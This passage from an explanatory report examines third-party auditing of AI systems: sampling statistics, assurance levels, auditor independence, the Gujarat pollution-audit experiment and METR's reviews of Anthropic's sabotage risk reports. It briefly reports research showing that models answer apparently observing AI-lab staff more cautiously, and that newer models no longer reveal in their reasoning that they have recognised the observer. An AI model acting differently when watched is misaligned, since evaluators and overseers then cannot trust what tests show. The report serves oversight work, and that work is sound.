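Reading every record may take too long, so reviewers often sample. The arithmetic is the same as for the sessions that the detector didn't flag. At an error rate of 5%, the chance of finding no errors in 59 records picked at random is

$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.0485$$

If the true error rate were 5% or more, a sample of 59 would contain no errors less than 5% of the time. A reviewer who finds none can therefore reject an error rate of 5% or more at 95% confidence, and 59 is the smallest sample that allows this.

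A reviewer who wants to allow one error needs 93 records. The chance of finding at most one error among them, if the true rate is 5%, is

$$0.95^{93} + 93 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{92} \approx 0.04998$$

The reviewer has to choose between these plans before starting. Someone who reads 59 records, finds one error, and then reads another 34 in the hope of finding no more gives the developer two chances to pass. If the true error rate is 5%, the developer would then pass about 7.5% of the time.

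A limit of 5% can also be far too loose. Suppose the developer received 2,443 complaints from insurers and policyholders in a quarter, counted 43 as incidents and dismissed the other 2,400. The reviewer reads 59 of the dismissed complaints and agrees with every decision. This rules out 120 or more wrongly dismissed complaints, but there could still be 100, which is more than twice the published number of incidents. To rule out 12 or more, the reviewer would have to read about 530 of the dismissed complaints.

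As in monitoring, random sampling often misses rare, severe failures. A single complaint about a serious privacy breach would have about a 2.5% chance of being among the 59 sampled, the same as a complaint about a misspelled name. The reviewer should therefore read every complaint that mentions privacy, a lawyer or a refused payment, and sample the rest. Financial auditors similarly tend to check all the largest transactions.

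A targeted search depends on somebody having thought of the failure, which is one reason experts disagree about randomly sampling AI models' behaviour. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that reviewing random interactions doesn't let people anticipate new problems. The claims reviewer needs both methods, because only the random sample can be used to estimate the error rate.

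### Tests, interviews and disputes

The reviewer should then repeat a few tests of their own choosing. The easiest check is to have new handlers reread 200 of the original 2,000 summaries without seeing the earlier verdicts, which would show whether the first handlers were too lenient. A better check is to run version 4 on new claims. If the reviewer tries 500 and finds 19 omissions, the rate is 3.8%, with a 95% interval of about 2.4% to 5.9%. That is consistent with the published 3.1% but also with a true rate of 5%, so a small repeat can expose an invented figure but not one that is slightly too low.

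Interviews help the reviewer make sense of the records. Chiodo says that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that "these auditors need access to people, primarily." The reviewer should talk to the handlers and engineers without their managers present, and ask which results they expected to see on the public page. A handler who spent weeks reading handwritten claims would probably mention it. Chiodo also thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. For the claims assistant, that would include an engineer and an experienced claims handler.

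Before publication, the reviewer should show the developer a draft so that it can correct factual errors. The developer might argue that the handwritten test was only a pilot and didn't need to appear. This is easy to settle if the methodology requires the developer to publish every test on more than 200 claims, but hard if it has no rule on which tests to publish. If the two sides still disagree, the reviewer should publish the developer's objection with a reply.

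Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This delay is fair for a security flaw, provided the assessor still describes what was wrong before the fix.

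### Limited and reasonable assurance

Under ISAE 3000, a standard written by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), the reviewer gives either reasonable or limited assurance. According to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), an audit of financial statements provides reasonable assurance, and a review of financial statements provides limited assurance, which gives less confidence.

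For reasonable assurance, the reviewer gathers enough evidence to state a positive opinion, such as "In our opinion, the omission rate is correct in all material respects." An error is material if it could affect the reader's decisions. For limited assurance, the reviewer does less work, often relying more on questions and comparisons, and states a negative conclusion, such as "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the omission rate is materially wrong." A reviewer who notices a likely material error has to investigate it further, even for limited assurance.

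A reviewer who has done very little work can easily say that nothing came to their attention, so a limited assurance conclusion means little without an account of the work. ISAE 3000 requires the reviewer to summarise that work in the report. Neither limited nor reasonable assurance corresponds to a percentage, and a sample that supports 95% confidence about one set of records doesn't make the whole opinion 95% certain.

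The reviewer can also qualify an opinion, state that the documentation is wrong as a whole, or decline to give an opinion for lack of evidence. For the claims assistant, the opinion might read:

> We examined the published test results for version 4. In our opinion, the omission rate of 3.1% for typed English claims is correct in all material respects. The statement that the developer did not test handwritten claims is false, because the developer tested 1,000 of them and found omissions in 140. We searched the test logs, timesheets and complaints from July to September. We relied on the supplier's description of the base model without checking it. This opinion does not apply to version 5.

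### Certifying a management system

A developer may instead offer a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems. A management system is the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. A related standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the competence and consistency of those who issue the certificates (ISO, 2025; IEC, 2025).

The certifier would ask whether the claims developer has a procedure for testing new versions, whether staff follow it and whether someone corrects mistakes. The certificate applies to the organisation and doesn't confirm any figure about the assistant. A certified developer could still publish 0.31% instead of 3.1%, though its procedures should make this less likely.

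Certification has one advantage: a good procedure remains useful when the product changes, whereas a verified error rate applies to one version. An insurer would ideally want both. But an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not evidence of the error rate, so it does not meet an insurer's request for that evidence.

### The frontier auditing proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed plan for reviewing the largest developers. It covers companies whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best, mainly those that keep their models' parameters private. Auditors would verify a company's safety and security claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence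 on AI.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate audit of one product can still be misleading about the company's risks. The company may have a riskier model that the auditors never saw. It may change a filter or add a tool after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous when combined. Thieves may be able to reach the model's parameters through an internal system even if the public product is secure. Auditors therefore need to examine models and systems, computing hardware and how the company makes decisions.

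The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Access is cumulative, so each level includes what the levels below it have.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Access | What auditors can detect | What they can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents; interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
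| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some access to model internals; samples of training logs and data; records of computing power, decisions and incidents; interviews across departments | Careless safety work; cherry-picked test results; policies that staff ignore in the areas examined | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data; safety-related messages; the right to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Compromised monitoring tools or hardware; collusion between several parties |
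| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs throughout the company's infrastructure; hardware for destructive testing; inspections at short notice by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to cheat; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

An auditor at AAL-1 might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could add that the company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and that the company followed its own rules for the release. At AAL-3, the auditor could confirm that the company had done no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. AAL-4 is for cases where nobody is willing to trust the company at all, such as an agreement between the United States and China.

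Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only with large, early investments. Transluce's six-week pilot looks closest to AAL-1 because it covers a few models and one group of evaluations.

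Much of what a developer publishes would go largely unverified at AAL-1. The auditor would have only the company's own account of how it trained the model, so couldn't check a summary of the training data. At AAL-2, the auditor would see part of the data and could confirm that it includes a particular source. Confirming that a source is absent would require searching all the data, which the auditor could do only at AAL-3.

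Under the proposal, auditors would also look for withheld information, though mainly at the highest levels. The methods include accounting for all the company's computing power to find undisclosed models, comparing public documents with private ones, sampling logs at random, and offering rewards to whistleblowers. Comparing documents and sampling logs take little enough work to be done at AAL-1, and an auditor who does neither is testing only the accuracy of what the company chose to disclose. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors can.

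The levels are a useful vocabulary, but they combine how sure the auditor is with how much of the company they examined. A reviewer could become very sure of the 3.1% omission rate in a few weeks, without several years of access to everything. The lists of what auditors can detect at each level are informed guesses. A company could test them by planting false statements in its documents and counting how many the auditors find.

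The claims developer falls outside the proposal because it adapts another company's model without greatly extending what the model can do. Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the base model. Until that happens, the claims reviewer can only state which facts about the base model came from the supplier.

### Carnegie Mellon's prototype

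*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) offers a process that would suit the claims developer better. The paper uses "assurance" to mean a cooperative examination, repeated throughout development, of how people built a system and how it turned out. It uses "audit" to mean a more punitive check of the outcome afterwards. Accountants use the words differently, since an audit is how they provide reasonable assurance.

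The reviewer first identifies people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users, and members of the communities the system affects. The reviewer interviews them about each stage of the system's life, from the decision to build it through data, modelling and testing to monitoring, and focuses on the stages each person was responsible for. The reviewer also collects data, code, models and documents.

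The reviewer then grades each topic twice against a maturity matrix with four levels of practice: lagging, basic, intermediate and industry-leading. The interviews are used to grade the process, and the collected material is used to grade the outcome. One topic is whether a system fits the organisation's existing work. A team that never considered how people do the task today gets "lagging" for process. The outcome grade is "lagging" if the current way of working is better than the AI system in every relevant respect.

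The draft opinion, *AI Assurance Report*, gives one of four ratings to the whole system and to each of five groups of stages. The lowest rating means the reviewer didn't get enough access to judge. The other three mean that the system falls short of baseline expectations, meets them without evidence of best practice, or meets best practice. The report lists the people interviewed and the material examined, and recommends how to move up a level on each topic graded "lagging" or "basic".

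Rating poor access openly is a good idea, because a developer that refuses documents can't then advertise a clean review. But the opinion is based on "the information provided to us", and the template has no section for describing a search for other information or for stating how confident the reviewer is. A review that follows the template would help the claims developer improve its testing more than it would help an insurer decide whether to believe the 3.1% figure.

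Kim and colleagues tried the process on two real systems. The first was a tool for tagging business documents that a large private firm had already retired. The researchers interviewed four employees and learned that leaders had pushed for the project partly to show that the business was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it would work. The team hadn't properly consulted the intended users, and one designer described "building something that no one was asking for". The second system helped a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. Seven people took part, including three end users, one of whom wanted information about the model's effects but had no way to get it. Three different teams had worked on the system over time, and some of the earlier teams' knowledge had been lost.

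A reviewer would struggle to find these kinds of problem in a log. The trials were small, though, and tested only half of the method. The researchers didn't collect the data, performance results or documents needed to grade outcomes, and they didn't interview anyone from the affected communities. They also used the first trial to design the matrix, so that trial is weak evidence that the matrix works.

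Six experts then heard a ten-minute presentation and gave their opinions. Most found the framework comprehensive and thought professionals could use it. One found it too high-level, and another thought it suited general-purpose AI less well. A lawyer at a car company couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to a third-party review. Kim and colleagues accept that the incentives for such reviews don't yet exist, and suggest reviewing a project before anyone builds it, when problems are cheapest to fix.

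### What a review can't settle

A reviewer can confirm that the developer ran a test as described, but the test may still be a bad one. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports many open questions about evaluation science. If nobody knows how well a test predicts harm in real use, the reviewer can't find out by confirming that the score was reported accurately. The claims reviewer has less of this problem, because they can check directly whether a summary includes an exclusion clause. Verifying a claim that the assistant "treats claimants fairly" would be much harder.

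Models may also behave differently for a reviewer than for ordinary users. Krywko describes research by Transluce that gave models the same tasks while varying who seemed to be asking. The differences were small on average, but models tended to answer people from AI laboratories more cautiously. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones don't, which makes the effect harder to spot.

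The timing of a review limits it too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version of a model couldn't have caught the July break-in at Hugging Face, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. A system can also change after the review. Version 5 of the claims assistant came out on October 12, so if the reviewer signs the opinion in November, it will correctly describe an earlier version that insurers no longer use.

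Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit conclusion state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and automatically lapse or lose status when any of those conditions changes materially. Auditors would reassess slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, examine new releases and incidents as they happen, and use software to monitor fast-changing behaviour. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new review.

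The claims developer can also use the dependency record that flags outdated error rates to flag outdated opinions. When version 5 replaces the base model, the page would mark the opinion on the 3.1% rate as expired. Because the methodology and most of the staff would be the same, the reviewer would only need to trace the 5.9% rate to its log, repeat part of the test, and search the records created since September.

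## Whether reviewers are independent and what their reviews have changed

In an invented example, the reviewer of an AI claims assistant reported that the developer had falsely denied testing it on handwritten claims. The developer now needs a review of version 5 and can hire whomever it likes. No rule stops it from choosing a milder reviewer, who could guess that the first one was replaced because of that report.

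The first reviewer was only partly independent. They neither worked for the developer nor bought its product, so they met the basic definition of a third party. But the developer had chosen them, paid them and could decide not to ask them back.

| Part of independence | Weak arrangement | Stronger arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The developer picks the reviewer | An insurers' association draws one from a list |
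| Payment | The developer negotiates each fee | The association pays a fixed fee from a levy on all developers |
| Dismissal | The developer can end the contract at any time | Only the association can end it, and it must publish the reason |
| Scope | The developer lists the statements to check | The reviewer can add any published statement |
| Publication | The developer approves the report | The developer can correct facts and request redactions, and the reviewer describes what is missing |
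| Other business | The reviewer also sells the developer advice | The reviewer sells it nothing else during the contract or for two years afterwards |

A reviewer can earn more from other work for a company than from reviewing it. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding much of its debt.

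Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) points out that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. They can also turn away reviewers they didn't choose. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) describes reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

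Developers also tend to set the scope of the review. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, writes that developers may engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". This is sensible engineering advice, but it lets the developer decide which signals are meaningful.

A government tester doesn't depend on AI companies for money, but it may not be independent of politics. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's centre for AI standards and testing, have been reporting informally to a White House office. If the White House favoured or disliked a particular company, those staff might find that hard to ignore.

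### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how much these arrangements matter comes from an experiment on factories in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Many factories there had to hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions and report them to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

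The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers picked about half of the plants at random for a new system and left the rest as they were. The new system randomly assigned an auditor to each plant. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurements. Technicians then repeated the readings at a random sample of plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their own readings had been accurate.

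Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust). The researchers' own measurements put the true share at 59%. Auditors systematically reported readings just below the limit, which suggests that many knew what result they needed before they took measurements.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported more honestly when the plant didn't choose or pay them and someone might check their work, so the new system didn't simply attract more honest people.

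Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. This is the most encouraging result, because accurate audits do little for the people breathing the air unless plants pollute less.

Plants in the new system got random assignment, central payment and rechecks together, so the experiment can't clearly show how much each contributed or whether one alone would have been enough.

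### What carries over to AI

The incentive problem applies most directly to AI reviews, because a reviewer who wants to be rehired has the same reason to please an AI developer as an auditor in Gujarat had to please a factory.

A simple test is to check whether developers' results also cluster just below a limit, as the suspicious readings did. Suppose ten developers of claims software each promise to keep their omission rate below 5%, and seven publish rates between 4.7% and 4.9%. The insurers would have a strong reason to pay for a recheck, although the products could all be about equally good.

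Rechecks suit the claims assistant well because an insurers' association could make careless or dishonest work risky for the reviewer without rereading everything. The association could have its own handlers reread a random 20 of every 100 summaries that the reviewer checked. If the reviewer had misreported 10 of the 100, there would be about a 90% chance that the 20 included at least one of them.

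Reviews of general claims are harder to recheck than measurements of particulates, which have an agreed unit, a legal limit and a standard measurement method. The claim that "the risk of sabotage is very low" has none of these, so two honest and competent reviewers could disagree about it. Paying reviewers for agreeing with a second opinion would then reward conventional answers and penalise a reviewer who noticed something new.

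Random assignment also needs plenty of qualified reviewers. Few organisations can test the most advanced models, and they specialise, so a random draw might assign biologists to examine a company's monitoring software. An evaluator who upsets one of the handful of large developers also risks losing a large part of its potential work, a risk that an auditor with hundreds of factories nearby does not face.

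An AI reviewer may also learn how a developer trains its models, which would be useful to competitors, whereas a soot reading is of little use to a rival factory. The Gujarat plants probably cut their emissions because the auditors reported to a regulator that could punish polluters. An accurate report on an AI model may not go to anyone with that power.

### The dispute over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". In October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, for fear that the findings would reveal trade secrets.

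They were especially worried about embedded evaluators, who work inside the company and might take what they learn to a rival. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators as they work. Another was to bar embedded evaluators from working at two companies at once. Both would reduce the risk of leaks, but an engineer is less likely to mention an ignored warning with a colleague listening, and an evaluator limited to one developer can't compare it with others and depends on it more.

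*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises the timeline and the companies' replies. Two people said both companies wanted strict control over publication until at least October 5. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some reviewers seemed to have progressed by October 8.

Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its work with reviewers. It said its existing partners choose their own methods, reach their own findings and decide what to publish. It said a firm new to Anthropic's models needs the company's approval for its reports while the firm gets to know the models. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports. It said it normally removes only confidential details, and that reviewers are free to mention any large cuts.

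Anthropic's rule for new firms is hard to justify. Inexperience is a good reason to let Anthropic correct mistakes before publication, but not to give it a veto. A new firm also has the least bargaining power and the most to gain from being invited back. OpenAI's position is more reasonable, though reviewers should also be able to disclose small cuts, such as a single deleted number, because these can matter more than long ones.

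Signed terms are better evidence than these positions, which were changing within days and were described by people Reuters didn't name. Transluce's terms allow redactions, roughly as OpenAI had told Reuters, but the ban on publishing results about internal-only models goes well beyond removing details. Looser terms seem possible, since one contract that Reuters saw states that the companies already using it let reviewers publish confidential details without the company's consent.

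### Conditions for evaluators

A month before the Reuters report, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that evaluate AI, had proposed its own terms in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter, signed by more than 100 people including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, sets five conditions.

First, evaluators should be independent, with full editorial control, and should disclose and mitigate their conflicts of interest. No frontier AI company should own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find. Second, companies should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree. Third, evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. Fourth, they need protection from lawsuits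 and from loss of funding if they reach unflattering conclusions. Finally, they should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work.

The condition on other business would exclude some reviewers who are already at work. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays Faculty and said in the same announcement that this is not how it should work, according to the headline of a story that Stan links to. Faculty may do excellent work, but Accenture has a reason to want Claude to look safe, because it and Anthropic had announced a partnership in December 2025 to help large companies adopt Claude.

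The letter is weakest on redactions. It allows a company a limited time to redact information, and only to protect certain interests, including intellectual property. But a person familiar with the companies' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that what the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. A company could therefore use the exception to withhold information that evaluators need. The letter would be stronger if it also specified who decides when a company and an evaluator disagree about a redaction.

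Several signatories run evaluation organisations, so they would get more work if companies accepted the letter. This doesn't make their conditions wrong, and some would restrict the signatories' own organisations.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1, the forum's standard for evaluators, which the letter recommends, is too lax. He says its employment check misses recent jobs at the company, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but doesn't expressly forbid control by one, and it is lenient about family, friends and colleagues. An evaluator's donors may also hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

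Most of these gaps would be easy to close. An evaluator could publish its donors' holdings and ban its staff from discussing jobs with a company they are reviewing. A bill in New York would let the state bar reviewers' employees from working for a frontier developer for some time after they leave (State of New York). Bak-Coleman's point about future access is harder to address, because disclosure doesn't remove an evaluator's fear of not being invited back. To remove that fear, someone other than the developer would have to control the invitation.

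He goes too far when he calls the evaluations clearly captured. The gaps show only that an evaluator could be biased. To show that a particular finding was biased, he would need evidence like the technicians' readings in Gujarat.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with many members who worry about AI causing a catastrophe. If those ties bias evaluators, they probably make them too quick to find danger, whereas the ties Bak-Coleman describes would make them too slow. An evaluator could have both kinds of ties, and there is no reason to expect the biases to cancel out. Using several evaluators with different views, the letter's second condition, is a better answer than searching for people with no views.

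### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. These reviews show what an outside reviewer can get from a cooperative developer and how much of the exchange the public sees.

In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage, in which a model deliberately undermines the people using it. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on the model Claude Opus 4.6. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed one section of Anthropic's February risk report, on the risk of catastrophe if models automate AI research.

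| Review | What METR saw besides the public report | Revisions |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, pilot sabotage report | Redacted and unredacted drafts; further evidence in writing and in conversation | Several to both the report and the review |
| March 2026, sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report; a draft of Anthropic's internal review; answers to more than two dozen questions | Separate reviews of the February 11 and March 3 versions |
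| May 2026, section on automated research | Five passages missing from the public version; a draft of the internal review; answers to more than two dozen questions | An original and an updated review, with more changes to the public report expected |

This is far more access than an insurer or a member of the public could expect. The draft internal reviews are especially useful because they let METR compare what Anthropic's own critics wrote with what the company published.

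METR also reviewed Anthropic's redactions to the Opus 4.6 report. It considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether METR agreed with the stated reasons, whether the cuts fairly balanced the company's legitimate interests against the public's, and whether the missing text was material (METR (2026)). In 2025, METR had found the redactions to the pilot report justified on balance. It also tries to mark each place where its conclusions rest on non-public evidence, so readers know which parts they have to take on trust.

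*Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as writing that "our work with METR helped accelerate some changes in our practices". According to the post, METR interviewed an Anthropic employee as part of its review to verify many of the company's claims. Anthropic also credited METR's questions with bringing some points to light. This is good evidence that the questions were useful, since companies don't often volunteer that an outsider noticed something first. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had listed each change with its date.

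It is harder to see who gave way when Anthropic and METR disagreed. In 2025, both revised their documents several times before publishing, so a reader of the final versions may not know which objections METR had raised and then dropped. The 2026 practice is better because METR published both versions of each review, with an appendix on the differences. If an objection disappears, a reader can at least ask whether Anthropic produced new evidence or just changed the wording.

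The timing of the reviews was less satisfactory. METR published its review of the Opus 4.6 report on March 12, about four weeks after the date of the first version. The review of the section on automated research came out on May 8, more than two months after the month named in the report's title. An insurer could wait that long for an opinion on a stable product, but a frontier developer may release another model in the meantime.

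The reviews also depend on someone asking for them. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which doesn't run the business, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but hadn't. He thinks it should request one next time. This seems right, as it would also move the choice of reviewer a little further from the executives whose work is being reviewed.

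METR's largest review, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, covers four companies, any of which could have withdrawn partway through for any reason. But METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made only minor edits in response. This handling of the draft meets the forum's standard for editorial control.

But the companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it thought the missing text was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls a subjective judgment. Some details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. METR could have published the number of redactions and a general description of each without revealing any secrets.

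Developers' right to withdraw from a review is a bigger problem. Suppose four developers of claims software agree to a joint review, and the one with the worst results leaves a week before publication. The report would then describe the other three accurately but make the industry look safer than it is. A reviewer should insist on naming anyone who withdraws and describing how far the work had got.

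### How companies respond to findings

Anthropic's acknowledgement of METR appears to be unusual. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026 by Stephen Casper and three co-authors at Harvard, is the broadest study of what companies do with outsiders' findings. They collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026 and identified 1,120 distinct findings in them.

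From these, Casper and his co-authors identified 211 adverse findings, meaning that a test had revealed something about an identifiable model or developer that could be a safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks. Of those, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a public response by the company to each one. The response had to be a specific and proportionate measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had to credit the finding explicitly.

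The study found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. It found some uptake by governments and other policymakers for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

Companies may have acted on some of the findings counted in the 86%, since a company may fix a fault without saying so, or announce the fix without mentioning who found the fault. Companies may also have fixed other problems so early that no evaluator published them, and the sample wouldn't include those fixes. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154, there would still be 77 significant findings, or 43% of the total, with no response. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the real figure is higher or lower.

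The study is therefore better evidence about accountability than about safety. An evaluator who can't find out whether a company fixed a fault doesn't know whether to test for it again, and customers don't know whether to take precautions. The study's criteria also don't establish that the 25 documented responses worked, since a company could announce a new filter that barely helps.

Casper and his co-authors compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and conclude that AI needs formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up. US aviation has a procedure that would be easy to copy. When accident investigators make a safety recommendation to the Department of Transportation, the department must reply within 90 days and give reasons if it refuses.

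The claims developer could accept a similar duty in its contract with the reviewer. The developer might respond to the 140 omissions in 1,000 handwritten claims by blocking such claims until it has a fix, and the reviewer could then test another 1,000. If the assistant then omitted 60 exclusions, the public page should give the original finding, the developer's response and the new rate of 6%. An insurer could see that the review had led to changes and that handlers still need to read the exclusions themselves.

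### Accreditation, pooled funding and liability

Governments and campaigners have proposed ways to make outside reviews more trustworthy. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) is part of a project that identifies eight conditions for effective assessment. It warns that a poor system could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It gives the example of a 2021 New York City law on audits of hiring software, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

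All three failures could happen with the claims assistant. Reviewers might check the error rate on typed claims without checking how often handlers read the papers. They might count insurers' losses from wrong payments but not claimants' losses from wrong refusals. And if a claimant sued, the developer might show the judge a favourable certificate that did not cover claims like hers.

The most popular proposal is accreditation, in which an official body would check that a reviewer has the skills, procedures and independence to do the job. This could bring some order to the field, which is fragmented and largely ad hoc according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025), written with the Center for Democracy and Technology.

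The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considers three models: certifying individual reviewers, certifying their methods, and accrediting firms. While preparing it, the government found that reviewers struggled with skills shortages, poor access to information and the speed of change in AI, according to ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*. Accreditation would help with skills, but it wouldn't give reviewers access to records that a developer refuses to share.

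Some of the support comes from people who would profit. Avani Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, fairly asks who audits the AI auditors and criticises a loophole in the White House Accord (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). But Schellman sells the accredited AI assurance that her article discusses, and a rule requiring accreditation would keep out some of its competitors. ICAEW is a professional body for accountants, who sell assurance. Fathom has less to sell, but it campaigns for licensed verification organisations.

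Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* draws an analogy with financial auditing. In the United States, it took decades and several scandals to build up shared accounting rules, licences for accountants, an oversight board and clear liability. This history doesn't show that licences were what made audits more reliable, since Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron, had licensed accountants. After Enron collapsed, Congress put committees of independent directors in charge of hiring auditors and banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, though companies still pay for their own audits.

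In Gujarat, auditors whom the regulator had already certified reported that 7% of plants exceeded the pollution limit, when the true share was 59%. Accreditation can exclude people who don't know how to do the work, but these auditors probably did. An accrediting body for AI reviewers should therefore redo a random sample of each reviewer's work and publish how often the results differ, at least for claims that can be checked.

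The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) comes closest to the Gujarat system by proposing a federal clearinghouse that would accredit audit firms, collect fees from the industry and assign auditors to audits as a neutral intermediary. Developers would no longer choose their auditors or pay them directly. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* also describes the present funding of assessors as unsustainable.

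The main flaw in the clearinghouse plan is its opt-in fee structure. The plants in Gujarat couldn't leave the new system if they disliked their auditor, but a developer that expects a bad report would have a strong incentive to stay out of the clearinghouse and keep hiring its own reviewer. Buyers could counter this by accepting only clearinghouse reviews. If a few large insurers did so, the claims developer would probably join.

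The clearinghouse would also need protection from the government that runs it. The proposal acknowledges that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies more open to political influence, and the reports about CAISSI suggest that the risk is more than theoretical. A body that assigns auditors at random, by a published method that anyone can check, would at least be harder to influence than one that chooses them at its own discretion.

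Liability would give reviewers a financial reason to be careful. Financial auditors can be liable for false assurance. NTIA's *Independent evaluations* describes one commenter's view that AI audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions if AI auditors face the same risk. NTIA itself stresses that auditors need to disclose the scope and method of their work, especially where no common standards exist.

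The danger is that reviewers who could be sued over a wrong opinion, but not over a useless one, would protect themselves by saying less. They would rather confirm that a document exists than that its figures are right. It would be better to make reviewers liable for claiming work they didn't do, or for doing it carelessly. If the claims reviewer reported searching the timesheets without opening them, an insurer that lost money as a result should be able to sue the reviewer. If the reviewer searched them properly but the developer had forged them, the insurer should sue the developer.

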